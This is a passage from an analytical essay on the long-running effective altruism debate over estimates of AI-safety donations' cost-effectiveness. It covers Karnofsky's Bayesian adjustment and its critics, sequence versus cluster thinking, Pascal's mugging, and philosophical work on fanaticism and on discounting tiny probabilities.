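The same disagreement had come up over Salamon's figure, in the 2011 LessWrong thread where Vassar endorsed it. Jacob Steinhardt wrote that a reasonable prior gives a low probability to something like eight lives per dollar, so believing it takes a lot of evidence. He added that people who accept sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions will usually be wrong. Paul Christiano replied that his prior contained "no such provisions" and that he could imagine many worlds in which a small amount of money has a disproportionate effect. He agreed there were good reasons to be suspicious, but wanted people to state them and work out how much they counted against the figure.

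Steinhardt also guessed that even unlimited funding would lower existential risk by only about 1%. If that means one percentage point, the reduction is worth 70 million lives, and at eight lives per dollar, less than $9 million would achieve all of it. So Salamon's figure is compatible with Steinhardt's guess for the first few million dollars, but not for the $61 million that her calculation implies.

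Karnofsky's critics thought his model misjudged how surprising a very good charity would be. The model uses a normal distribution, whose curve is about 10²² times lower at ten standard deviations from the middle than at the middle. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's post, Yudkowsky objected to a chart in which the prior and the estimate barely overlapped. He wrote that somebody who sees this should conclude that one of the two is wrong instead of averaging them. Another reader assumed that the charts only illustrated the arithmetic.

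Carl Shulman, who later wrote the paper on government spending with Thornley, made a more damaging objection in a comment on Karnofsky's November post. Vaccines in poor countries seemed to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. But if charities followed a normal distribution, only one in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, and only one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Under that assumption, no evidence, not even the eradication of smallpox, could convince anyone that a charity was 100 times as good as one that beat 90% of the others.

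Karnofsky accepted that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable. He thought a log-normal prior, in which charities differ by factors rather than fixed amounts, was defensible and would lead to the same broad conclusions.

### The 2013 reply

Steven Kaas tested that claim in a March 2013 LessWrong post, which MIRI paid for. Kaas first restated Karnofsky's point with an invented charity that has a 49.99% chance of achieving nothing, a 50% chance of achieving 1 unit of good, and a 0.01% chance of achieving 100. Its expected value is 0.51 units. An analyst then estimates that the charity will achieve 100 units. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, so an estimate of 100 is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as it is if the true value is 0 or 1. The estimate therefore raises the chance of 100 units to about 0.04%, which raises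 the expected value only to 0.54.

The point is sound, but it depends on the starting chance of a value of 100 being 0.01%. If that chance had been 1%, the same report would have raised the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

Kaas also raised a smaller objection, that a donor may count the prior twice. Suppose the raw evidence points to 10 with an error of 1, and a careful estimator has already averaged this with the prior and reported 5. A donor who treats the 5 as raw evidence and adjusts it again gets 2.5. Salamon's four probabilities already allowed for several ways to fail, so they may include some of a donor's scepticism, though they probably don't account for the poor record of ambitious charities in general. Kaas agreed that the choice of prior mattered much more than double counting.

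Suppose a typical charity saves a life for $50,000. Salamon's estimate of 12.5 cents per life is then 400,000 times as good. If the prior is normal, with a mean and standard deviation both equal to the typical charity's value, and the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted cost per life is still $50,000 to the nearest dollar.

Now suppose that the prior is log-normal and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's first post, understood GiveWell to believe in roughly that much variation among charities treating the same disease. The adjusted cost now depends on how wrong Salamon's estimate is likely to be:

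| Typical error in Salamon's estimate | Adjusted cost per life |
|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | $21 |
| Factor of 50 | $250 |
| Factor of 100 | $455 |
| Factor of 1,000 | $1,270 |

(The calculation averages the logarithms with Amodei's formula and then adds half the remaining variance, because the mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its midpoint. A reader named Guy Srinivasan had noticed that the original write-up mixed up the two.)

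VillageReach's $545 needs adjusting as well. With a typical error of a factor of three, it becomes about $770. AI safety and VillageReach are then equally good if the typical error in Salamon's estimate is a factor of about 250. The modest errors in the minicamp model, if independent, combined to a factor of about 50. With an error of that size, AI safety would still be about three times as good as VillageReach, compared with thousands of times as good on Salamon's own figure.

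The result is also very sensitive to the typical cost of $50,000. Barry calculated that the average charity treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, would save a life for $4,500 if GiveWell's assumptions were right. With $4,500 as the typical cost, AI safety comes out ahead however unreliable the estimate is. Even a charity nobody knows anything about beats VillageReach, at about $320 per life against $490, because it has a small chance of being thousands of times better than typical. This is a good reason not to take the log-normal model literally either.

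Karnofsky thought the important question was whether the chance of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. If it does, he expected the model's broad conclusions to hold. Kaas gave an example where the chance does fall faster, but the conclusions might not hold. In this example, the chance that a charity saves more than X lives per million dollars is (10/X)^1.5, for any X above 10. One charity in 1,000 then saves a life for $1,000 or less, but only about one in 700 million reaches Salamon's eight lives per dollar.

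If her estimate is either exactly right or worthless, a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right is enough to make donating to AI safety as good as saving a life for $1,000. Raising the chance from 1 in 700 million to 1 in 8,000 takes evidence that is about 90,000 times as likely if the estimate is right as if it is worthless. By comparison, a charity that claims to save a life for $1,000 needs evidence of about 1,000 to 1 to have an even chance of being that good.

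Kaas thought people met such standards all the time. If you run into an acquaintance in a foreign country, the odds against it being them may have been billions to one, but a good look at their face is enough to convince you. That look is strong evidence because a stranger would have had a different face. Salamon's calculation, however, would have looked much the same whether or not anyone could lower the risk from AI, because most of its inputs came from her judgement, so it is nowhere near 90,000 to 1 evidence.

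### Where Karnofsky and his critics agreed

In his answer to Kaas, Karnofsky began with what they agreed on. An enormous possible gain doesn't rule a charity out, and doesn't show that it is a good one either. Donors should support a charity working on existential risk only if it makes a strong case that it can have an effect. He wrote that he had never thought Bayesian adjustment defeated all such charities. It defeated those that offered no good argument except the size of the stakes. Kaas likewise thought that donors had to investigate each charity, and that a charity's estimates of its own effectiveness were probably biased upward. They still disagreed about how strong the case had to be, and probably about whether MIRI had made it. (Karnofsky had published a long critique of the Institute the year before.)

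He also said his argument did not require him to call any particular event nearly impossible. His prior was about how much better one action is than another, after counting all their effects. A donor who thinks AI safety is billions of times better than saving a child may have overestimated what AI safety research can do, or overlooked the later benefits of saving the child, who might grow up healthy and help make the world richer or more stable.

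Kaas had already tried to estimate one such effect. If a poor country of 100 million people brings space settlement forward by one month, saving one of its people brings it forward by about a fortieth of a second. Even counting all future generations, that is worth very little compared with a small cut in the risk of extinction. Helping poor countries could also make humanity safer, but Kaas thought it would be a major coincidence if saving lives there were the best way to do that. This weakens Karnofsky's reply but doesn't refute it, because other effects that a donor hasn't thought of could still be large.

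Karnofsky also argued that having a very low prior doesn't make someone closed-minded. If somebody is about to generate a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number is extremely unlikely, yet a single report of the result is enough to convince you. The example has the same weakness as Kaas's traveller, because people who support a cause have many reasons to overestimate its value, whereas someone reading out a random number has no particular reason to misreport it.

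Karnofsky (2014) tried to generalize the idea in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He compared a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads with an investment that pays $100 if an unfamiliar business goes public, which he guesses has a 50% chance of happening. Both have an expected value of $50, but he would rely on the second figure less. He proposed combining it with other views of the same decision, such as his own record as an investor, and weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

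Beckstead found a problem with Karnofsky's formula. In one example, one way of looking at an action gives it a value of 1,000, give or take 10, and another gives 10,000, give or take 100. The formula combines these to about 1,089. It gives the second view hardly any weight, only because that view's error is larger in absolute terms, even though the second view implies that the value is almost certainly well above 1,000. Beckstead would have expected Karnofsky to assign a probability to each view and average their values, weighted by those probabilities, which gives 5,500 if both views are equally likely to be right.

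Karnofsky's worked example avoids normal distributions, but it uses medians instead of means, as he acknowledged in a note added that July. He said the means would behave similarly, but that such long-tailed distributions made the means unrealistically high. This is a serious gap, because a donor who maximises expected value needs the mean, and supporters of AI safety were relying on the long tail.

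### What happened to the estimates that people could check

Researchers could at least check the estimates for global health. In 2011, GiveWell found that the deworming figure Crouch had relied on was wrong by a factor of about 100. Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases* gives the corrected cost as $326 per DALY instead of $3.41. The estimate for schistosomiasis had a misplaced decimal point, and the true range was $336 to $692.

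Crouch's cautious-looking calculation, which allowed for a loss of 26%, would now give about $440 per DALY, not $4.60. GiveWell also found that nearly all the projected benefit came from a single symptom, which was about a twentieth as severe as the calculation implied. GiveWell thought an expert on worms would have spotted this. A later post on GiveWell's blog gave an estimate that its author thought could still be off by a factor of five in either direction.

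The estimated cost of saving a life rose too. In *Another critique of effective altruism*, Steinhardt (2014) complained about overconfident claims based on too little research, and cited Singer as claiming in 2009 that $200 could save a life. As a commenter pointed out, this was somewhat unfair. Singer's 2009 book questioned that figure and gave a range of $200 to $2,000, although he had seemed to endorse $200 in a 1999 newspaper article. *Drowning children are rare* quotes an even more optimistic claim by Singer, that the price of a CD or a restaurant meal can mean life or death to more than one person.

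GiveWell's early estimate for mosquito nets was about $820 per life. Its later average was $5,500, according to The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, which is nearly seven times the early estimate and more than 27 times the $200. Some of the increase may be real, since prices rise and the cheapest opportunities may be funded first. But Karnofsky had written in 2011 that the more GiveWell investigated an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

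These corrections all went in the same direction, as one should expect even if the original errors did not. Decision analysts call the reason the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Suppose ten charities each achieve exactly 1 unit of good, and the estimates are unbiased, with normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, but a donor who picks that charity still achieves only 1 unit of good. People had noticed deworming because its estimate was unusually good, so the estimate was also unusually likely to contain an error in deworming's favour.

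The curse applies to AI safety at least as much, because supporters recommended it for having a far better estimate than anything else. But the size of past corrections doesn't settle whether AI safety is still the better donation. Compared with GiveWell's later figure of $5,500 per life, it is worse only if Salamon's estimate is too optimistic by a factor of more than 44,000. That error would be much larger than any found in global health, but the global health estimates started from data about sick people, and Salamon's had no comparable data.

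Coverage Critic notes that Muehlhauser, by then a former head of MIRI, and Karnofsky had both recommended Bayesian adjustment as the remedy. But the adjustment requires a prior, and two sensible people can choose priors that lead to opposite decisions. Coverage Critic thinks it a mistake to express every kind of uncertainty as a precise probability. Karnofsky's position was fairly similar, since he rarely wanted anyone to calculate the adjustment and used the mathematics mainly to defend a habit of distrusting weak evidence.

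### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky described that habit without the mathematics in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (June 2014). A sequence thinker builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count. If a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times better than another, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if it implied that the cause was ten times better.

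Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle space. The sequence thinker cuts the vaccination estimate by half for weak evidence and by half again for doubts about the organisation. The space estimate is cut by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for speculative inputs, a weaker organisation, less support from experts and a worse track record among similar charities, but it is still higher. The cluster thinker chooses vaccines from the same facts, because the evidence on the organisation, the experts and the track record is fairly reliable and all favours them.

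The sequence thinker's cuts divide the estimate for space research by 8,000 in total and the estimate for vaccines by 4, so space research still wins if its original estimate is more than 2,000 times higher. Salamon's estimate for AI safety was 4,360 times better than VillageReach's, so AI safety would still come out about twice as good after the same cuts. A sequence thinker could therefore be very pessimistic about the Institute and still donate to it.

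Karnofsky worried mainly that a single bad input can ruin a long chain of reasoning. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's ten-step argument for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, in which each step has a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out an unlikely eleventh condition, the conclusion would be badly wrong. The 30% in Salamon's calculation is open to the same objection.

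Rob Wiblin answered that cluster thinkers make a different kind of mistake. If they prefer a health charity to one that promotes space settlement, and astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, they change nothing, because space settlement already had the top score for potential impact. Wiblin suspected that they would be wrong less often than sequence thinkers, but that their mistakes would fall in the cases that matter most. Beckstead had a similar concern, and thought that a person with several reliable but minor reasons to do something should still hold back if they can see a way it might cause a nuclear meltdown, even if they are very unsure of it.

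Helen Toner, another commenter, thought that weighing many considerations in one's head looked a lot like rationalising, since a person who loses one argument can always produce another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook rationalising for this kind of weighing, and vice versa.

He did not want people to stop making calculations like Salamon's. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it helps people find unusual ideas and lets others see and criticise the assumptions, but he preferred cluster thinking for the final choice. An argument could earn more weight in that choice if people did enough work on its inputs, and he said he had sometimes underestimated how much work they had already done. For example, the views of effective altruists concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophes were most worrying had first looked to him like naive chains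 of logic, but he now considered them extremely important.

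## Do these calculations rest on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs?

Karnofsky also suspected the Institute's supporters of falling for Pascal's mugging, in which people act on a baseless claim because the promised payoff is enormous. Whether he was right depends largely on whose lives the calculation counts. If it counts only people now alive, a donation needs a real, though small, chance of making the difference to be justified, but if it counts everyone who might ever live, almost any chance is enough.

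### Two muggings

In the original version, from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but nobody could write down a probability small enough to cancel that many deaths, so a strict maximiser of expected value seems obliged to pay.

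Yudkowsky was mainly worried that threats like this would dominate an AI's decisions. One standard way to formalise Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. An extra arrow takes only a few bits, so for an AI that reasoned this way, the number of victims could grow much faster than the probability shrank. He presented the case as an unsolved problem, and wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. Some readers thought the chances cancel out, because the stranger might just as easily kill the people if he is paid. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and that with numbers this large even the slightest imbalance is enough to favour paying.

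*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to pay Pascal back ten times the contents of his wallet the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which ought to make the deal worthwhile, but Pascal isn't tempted because he doubts that the man has anything like that much money.

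The mugger claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger waits for this answer before naming the payoff, which is 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal would therefore give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

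Pascal's doubts grew with the size of the first offer, as they should have. In the second case, the mugger tricked him by getting him to settle on a probability before telling him the size of the payoff.

Salamon counted the 7 billion people on Earth, a number she couldn't raise to persuade a hesitant donor. A $545 gift to AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 7 billion to match VillageReach, and a donor who thinks the effect is smaller can decline. If 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, the gift only has to lower the risk by 1 in 10¹⁶. With Bostrom's highest figure, 10⁵² lives, the required reduction is 1 in 10⁵², and it is hard to imagine evidence that would convince a donor that the effect is positive but smaller than that.

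*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) is a sequel to the Pascal's mugging story in which the mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub. He relies on plausible claims about how long humanity might last and realistic odds that an everyday action could affect its survival, rather than on magic.

### A donation and a vote

In August 2010, Beckstead and Karnofsky argued about Pascal's mugging in the comments under GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit. Beckstead thought that each person's chance of making a difference was small mainly because so many people share the work. A voter in a swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the result makes a large difference to 10 million people, voting may be worth a few minutes, and nobody would call that a mugging. By the same reasoning, Beckstead wrote, it isn't a mugging to pay for a 1 in 10 million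 chance of cutting existential risk by 1%, an expected reduction of one in a billion.

Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion untimely deaths (one expected death) if he had high confidence in the number. He called it a mugging when a story had "no serious empirical grounding" and he could say only that it seemed very unlikely, but the stakes were so large that he was supposed to invest anyway. He felt this way about every project to reduce existential risk that he had discussed with its supporters.

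Beckstead replied that a person can know a probability is above some minimum without knowing the probability itself. For example, Beckstead couldn't say how likely the copper market was to boom in 30 years, but put the odds at no less than 1 in 1,000. Beckstead argued that the odds of many existential risks were also above some low threshold, and that ignoring them was also a choice, and could be a big mistake.

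Karnofsky would not give any minimum for the chance that the Institute would succeed, not even 1 divided by a number with 3↑↑↑↑3 zeros. This makes more sense as a refusal to give a number than as a literal claim, since no evidence could overcome odds that long and the post above the comments says that he was open to changing his mind. He added that someone confident that the chance was above 0.01% would reach different conclusions. That is right, because 0.01% of 7 billion is 700,000 lives, and VillageReach would need about $380 million to save that many.

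The copper example also has a weakness that neither of them mentioned. It sets a minimum for the chance of an event, but a donor needs a minimum for how much a gift changes that chance, and the change can be negative. A vote for a candidate can't cause the candidate to lose, but a donation to AI safety might speed up dangerous research or drive better people away from the subject. A 1 in 1,000 chance of helping therefore isn't enough if there is a similar chance of harm. Voters can also use polls and past elections to estimate how close the result will be.

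Beckstead conceded a different weakness, that millions of other people vote, while hardly anyone was working on existential risk. This doesn't obviously hurt the argument. As Beckstead noted, having fewer people on the problem could make each of them more important, if the work has any chance of succeeding.

Karnofsky also complained that the arguments were "non-contingent", meaning that they would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the particular proposal and the people carrying it out. Checking whether an argument depends on such facts is a useful way to identify a Pascal's mugging. Salamon's calculation does depend on them in principle, since a donor could lower the 40% or the 30% after learning something discouraging about the work. But if an argument requires only some chance of saving 10⁵² people, nothing a donor is likely to learn about the charity would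 change the answer.

### A fair chance for the whole effort

In 2013, before watching the video of Salamon's talk, Yudkowsky decided that he would disown the argument if Salamon put the chance of AI safety work saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less. He didn't take on long-term projects with odds that low. He thought there should be at least one effort against existential risk with better odds, and that somebody should start one if there wasn't. The 7% on Salamon's slide was well above his limit, and he pointed out that people start internet companies with odds like that.

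He applied the limit to the whole effort, not to each dollar. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, he wrote, each additional dollar has a tiny chance of deciding the result, so AI safety is no more a Pascal's mugging than any other big undertaking. It would be a mugging only if the whole route to safety had a tiny chance of working and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion.

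He is right that the size of a donation can't settle the matter. If $61 million buys a 7% chance of averting extinction and every dollar contributes equally, a $100 gift has about a 1 in 8.7 million chance of being decisive, which is close to the odds for Beckstead's swing-state vote. If 610,000 people each consider giving $100 but ignore chances below 1 in a million, none of them will give, and humanity will lose a 7% chance of averting extinction that they would all have been glad to buy together.

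Yudkowsky's own limit has the same problem when applied to research groups, however. If 2,000 groups each had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, his rule would reject every one of them, even though funding them all would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A hopeless group could also pass the rule by describing itself as part of "the effort to prevent extinction" and citing the whole effort's better odds. The donor still has to ask how much this group adds to the effort, which is the marginal question that Yudkowsky's distinction seemed to avoid.

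He also said he sometimes avoided things because of risks as small as 1 in 2,000. Work on AI safety is both a long-term project and a precaution against a danger, so it isn't clear which of his two standards should apply.

Another difficulty is that the 7% came from the people asking for support. One of Yudkowsky's critics pointed out that a mugger who declared himself 90% certain that people outside the Matrix will die would still be attempting a mugging, because what matters is the probability the person paying would assign. By that standard, Salamon's calculation is a reasonable bet for a donor who roughly agrees with her inputs. For Karnofsky, who saw no grounds for any of those inputs, it was much closer to the mugging in Bostrom's dialogue.

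### Is anything ever 10⁻⁶⁶?

The accusation reached a wider public through Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (August 2015). The journalist Dylan Matthews had gone to an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in California, where several people called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the risk from AI. When Matthews doubted that they could reduce that risk, they usually answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of doing so matters more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² future people are at stake. In an excerpt reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), Matthews replies that by the same reasoning we should pay a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless he gets $10 for a spell.

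Matthews also argued that the probabilities were made up. Perhaps giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, or by 10⁻⁶⁶. Multiplying by 10⁵² gives 10³⁵ expected lives saved in the first case and practically none in the second. Matthews didn't believe that anyone understood AI well enough to know which figure was right.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that a probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁶ is easy to rule out for a donation to MIRI. He imagines a researcher who is about to switch on a deadly AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building where he lands, and a newspaper falls on his face, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵,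 so anyone who uses 10⁻⁶⁶ is claiming that the donation is ten times less likely to work than the whole story is to happen. He concluded that "nothing is ever 10^-66" and that Matthews had added zeroes until the answer matched a feeling.

This is false as a general rule, since every particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. But Alexander is right that 10⁻⁶⁶ is a ridiculous estimate of the chance that a research charity succeeds. A net effect close to zero is less ridiculous, because it is the difference between the chance of helping and the chance of doing harm, which may be similar.

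Alexander defended using made-up numbers as long as they are remotely believable, and gave an example from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The group estimated that an average doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life to patients each year, but could add 300 by giving a tenth of a $150,000 salary to the best charities. Even if the first number were fifty times too low, the donations would still add more healthy years.

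The AI calculations have no such safety margin if they count only people now alive. To choose between AI safety and VillageReach, a donor then has to know whether a dollar lowers the risk of extinction by more or less than about 1 in 4 trillion. Salamon's inputs imply about 1 in 870 million, which favors AI safety, while Greaves and MacAskill's imply 1 in 100 trillion, which favors VillageReach. Neither number is absurd like 10⁻⁶⁶, and comparing them with the odds of tornadoes and lotteries won't tell a donor which to believe. Matthews chose silly numbers, but his objection is also a good one with realistic numbers. Alexander's reply works much better for someone who counts 10⁵² future lives, because both estimates are then far above the reduction in risk needed to favor AI safety.

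Alexander wrote that people concerned about AI mostly agreed that the mugging argument was shaky, and seldom used it. Ryan Carey made the same complaint in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015), pointing out that MIRI had rejected the argument years earlier and that MIRI's founder had invented the thought experiment as a puzzle. This describes MIRI's position fairly, but Matthews was reporting what people at the conference said, and Bostrom had published a calculation of this kind.

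Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026) that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that the Vox article had been wrong to dismiss AI. By then Matthews worked for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and admired the careers of several people from that weekend, including Chris Olah and Amanda Askell. The retraction concerns how important AI would become and how far to trust the people who predicted it, but doesn't mention the invented probabilities. A commenter on the EA Forum copy granted that the AI safety community had been right about progress in AI, but called whether they had changed the risk much "a different debate".

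Donors can't tell from a high estimate of the danger how much one donation would achieve. Even if the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, as many AI researchers believe, a gift could lower it by one in a billion, leave it unchanged or raise it.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Philosophers have since tried to find a theory that lets people refuse the mugger but still accept sensible gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every option has a serious drawback.

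In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and dies that night.

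There are three ways to respond. Under a reckless theory, every trade is worth making, so any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, there is some point at which no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a very slight drop in probability. The third option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means rejecting transitivity, the principle that an option must be better than everything that a worse option beats.

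Maximising expected value is reckless if the value of saving lives grows in proportion to their number, as it did in all the AI calculations. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that once enough people have good lives, additional good lives add almost nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with the example of a raffle. There is a 10% chance that a golden ticket is drawn, in which case a machine saves 1,000 people. Somebody offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. Nearly everyone would accept. With a second modification, the machine saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such steps, there is a 9.9% chance that the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and it saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original 10% chance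 of saving 1,000, although every step looked like an obvious improvement.

Timid theories also make the value of an action depend on events that it can't affect. If value has a ceiling and happy civilisations in other galaxies have already brought the universe close to it, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks these consequences are so bad that we should accept the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. His test case is a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Expected value theory favours the research. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism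 must let their ranking of options depend on remote matters such as events in ancient Egypt. They may also have to withhold a judgement they know they would make if they learned more.

He doesn't trust the intuition either, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In others, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good evidence that people shouldn't ignore a 1% chance, but much weaker evidence that they should act on a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

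Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse recklessness. They argue that it conflicts with some very plausible principles. They also argue that a reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any guaranteed finite one, which goes further than Bostrom's example, where the mugger promises only a finite number of days.

### Ignoring very small chances

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this under the name Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter in 1714. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well on average over a very long series of gambles, but that we live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of success.

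Wilkinson answers that this may be a good rule for one's own life but not for morality, since many people make moral choices and their gambles can average out together. Averaging works for gambles that succeed or fail independently, such as medical research projects. It fits AI safety less well, because all donors are betting on the same event. If humanity dies out, they all lose at once and have no later chance to make up the loss.

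The main difficulty is where to put the threshold, and what to compare with it. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) lists three proposals, namely about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Monton. If a donor compares the chance that their own gift is decisive with the threshold, these are the smallest gifts to AI safety that count for anything:

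| Threshold | Smallest gift, on Salamon's inputs | Smallest gift, on Greaves and MacAskill's |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (Condorcet) | $8,700 | $1 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ (Borel) | $870 | $100 million |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (Monton) | less than a cent | 5 cents |

With Borel's threshold and Salamon's inputs, a single gift of $900 is worth making, but the same money split into nine gifts of $100 is worthless. This can't be the right way to apply the threshold. Greaves and MacAskill would apply it to society's choices instead. They point out that people wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to guard against about a 1 in 1 million risk of dying, and nobody calls that fanatical. The probability they estimate for $1 billion of spending on AI safety is ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000.

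Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold causes similar trouble when the outcomes are divided finely. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but it can happen in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. A person who ignores all of them has nothing left to compare.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version without these defects, called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small probability's worth of outcomes at each end, except to break ties. The mugger's payoff is among the ignored outcomes at the top, so under this rule Pascal keeps his wallet.

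A gift to AI safety can pass this test. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and each discarded slice has a probability of 1%. Extinction then accounts for 9 of the remaining 98 percentage points, and a donation that lowers the risk by one in a billion lowers that share by about one in a billion too. A swing-state vote counts for the same reason. On this view, a donor's chance of making the difference can be arbitrarily small, provided that extinction and survival are both reasonably likely. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a tiny chance per dollar is no objection, and it even allows efforts that fall below his 1 in 2,000.

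But tail discounting is still timid, and Beckstead and Thomas think it is implausibly so. In the example, it would ignore a 0.9% risk of extinction. It also drops a future with 10⁵² people only if the chance of one is below 1%. If the chance is 2%, it keeps half of that chance, and then almost any reduction in the risk of extinction is again worth more than all the bednets in the world.

### How often can a donor assume a 1% chance?

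The latest form of the dispute is about chances that sound modest. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended the time of perils hypothesis against Thorstad with the longtermist's reply that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. On this argument, it is not enough for Thorstad to call the case for the hypothesis inconclusive.

Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. It consists of assigning a claim a probability such as 1% without much new evidence, then relying on the size of the payoff to make the expected value large. Anyone can invent more claims of this kind. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because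 there are so many and they can't all be true. The time of perils is also a detailed story, because it requires the risk to fall a long way soon and then stay low.

Chappell replied in the comments that the carols were far less credible than the time of perils. He said the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works, for readers who found that figure plausible. He was criticizing Thorstad's published paper, which he thought treated "inconclusive" as if it meant "negligible".

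Chappell's logic is sound, but Thorstad is right that it doesn't establish the 1%. Some of the other arguments Thorstad quotes are much more vulnerable to the objection that they rest on tiny probabilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives Bostrom's 10⁵² people a 0.01% chance, then adds that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some process that keeps doubling the number of happy minds would be worth far more. This argument can offset any probability, however small, by assuming a larger payoff, as Bostrom's mugger did.

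Thorstad's other objection is that longtermists use the gambit repeatedly, and each use lowers the estimate by one or more orders of magnitude. They use it for the time of perils, for very large populations, and for the chance that fanaticism is the correct theory. Beckstead and Thomas found that the last use is hard to resist for anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, because giving recklessness any credence at all then makes a person reckless.

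The earlier time-of-perils example shows how many 1% chances the calculation can include before bednets save lives more cheaply. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, saving a life costs one cent if the story is certain and $1 if it has a 1% chance of being true. A second assumption that has only a 1% chance even if the first is true raises the cost to $100, still far below the $4,000 for bednets. A third raises it to $10,000, and the distant future is no longer enough to make the donation better than bednets. Assuming a galactic population would leave room for several more 1% chances, but only for a donor who can defend the probability they assign to such a population.

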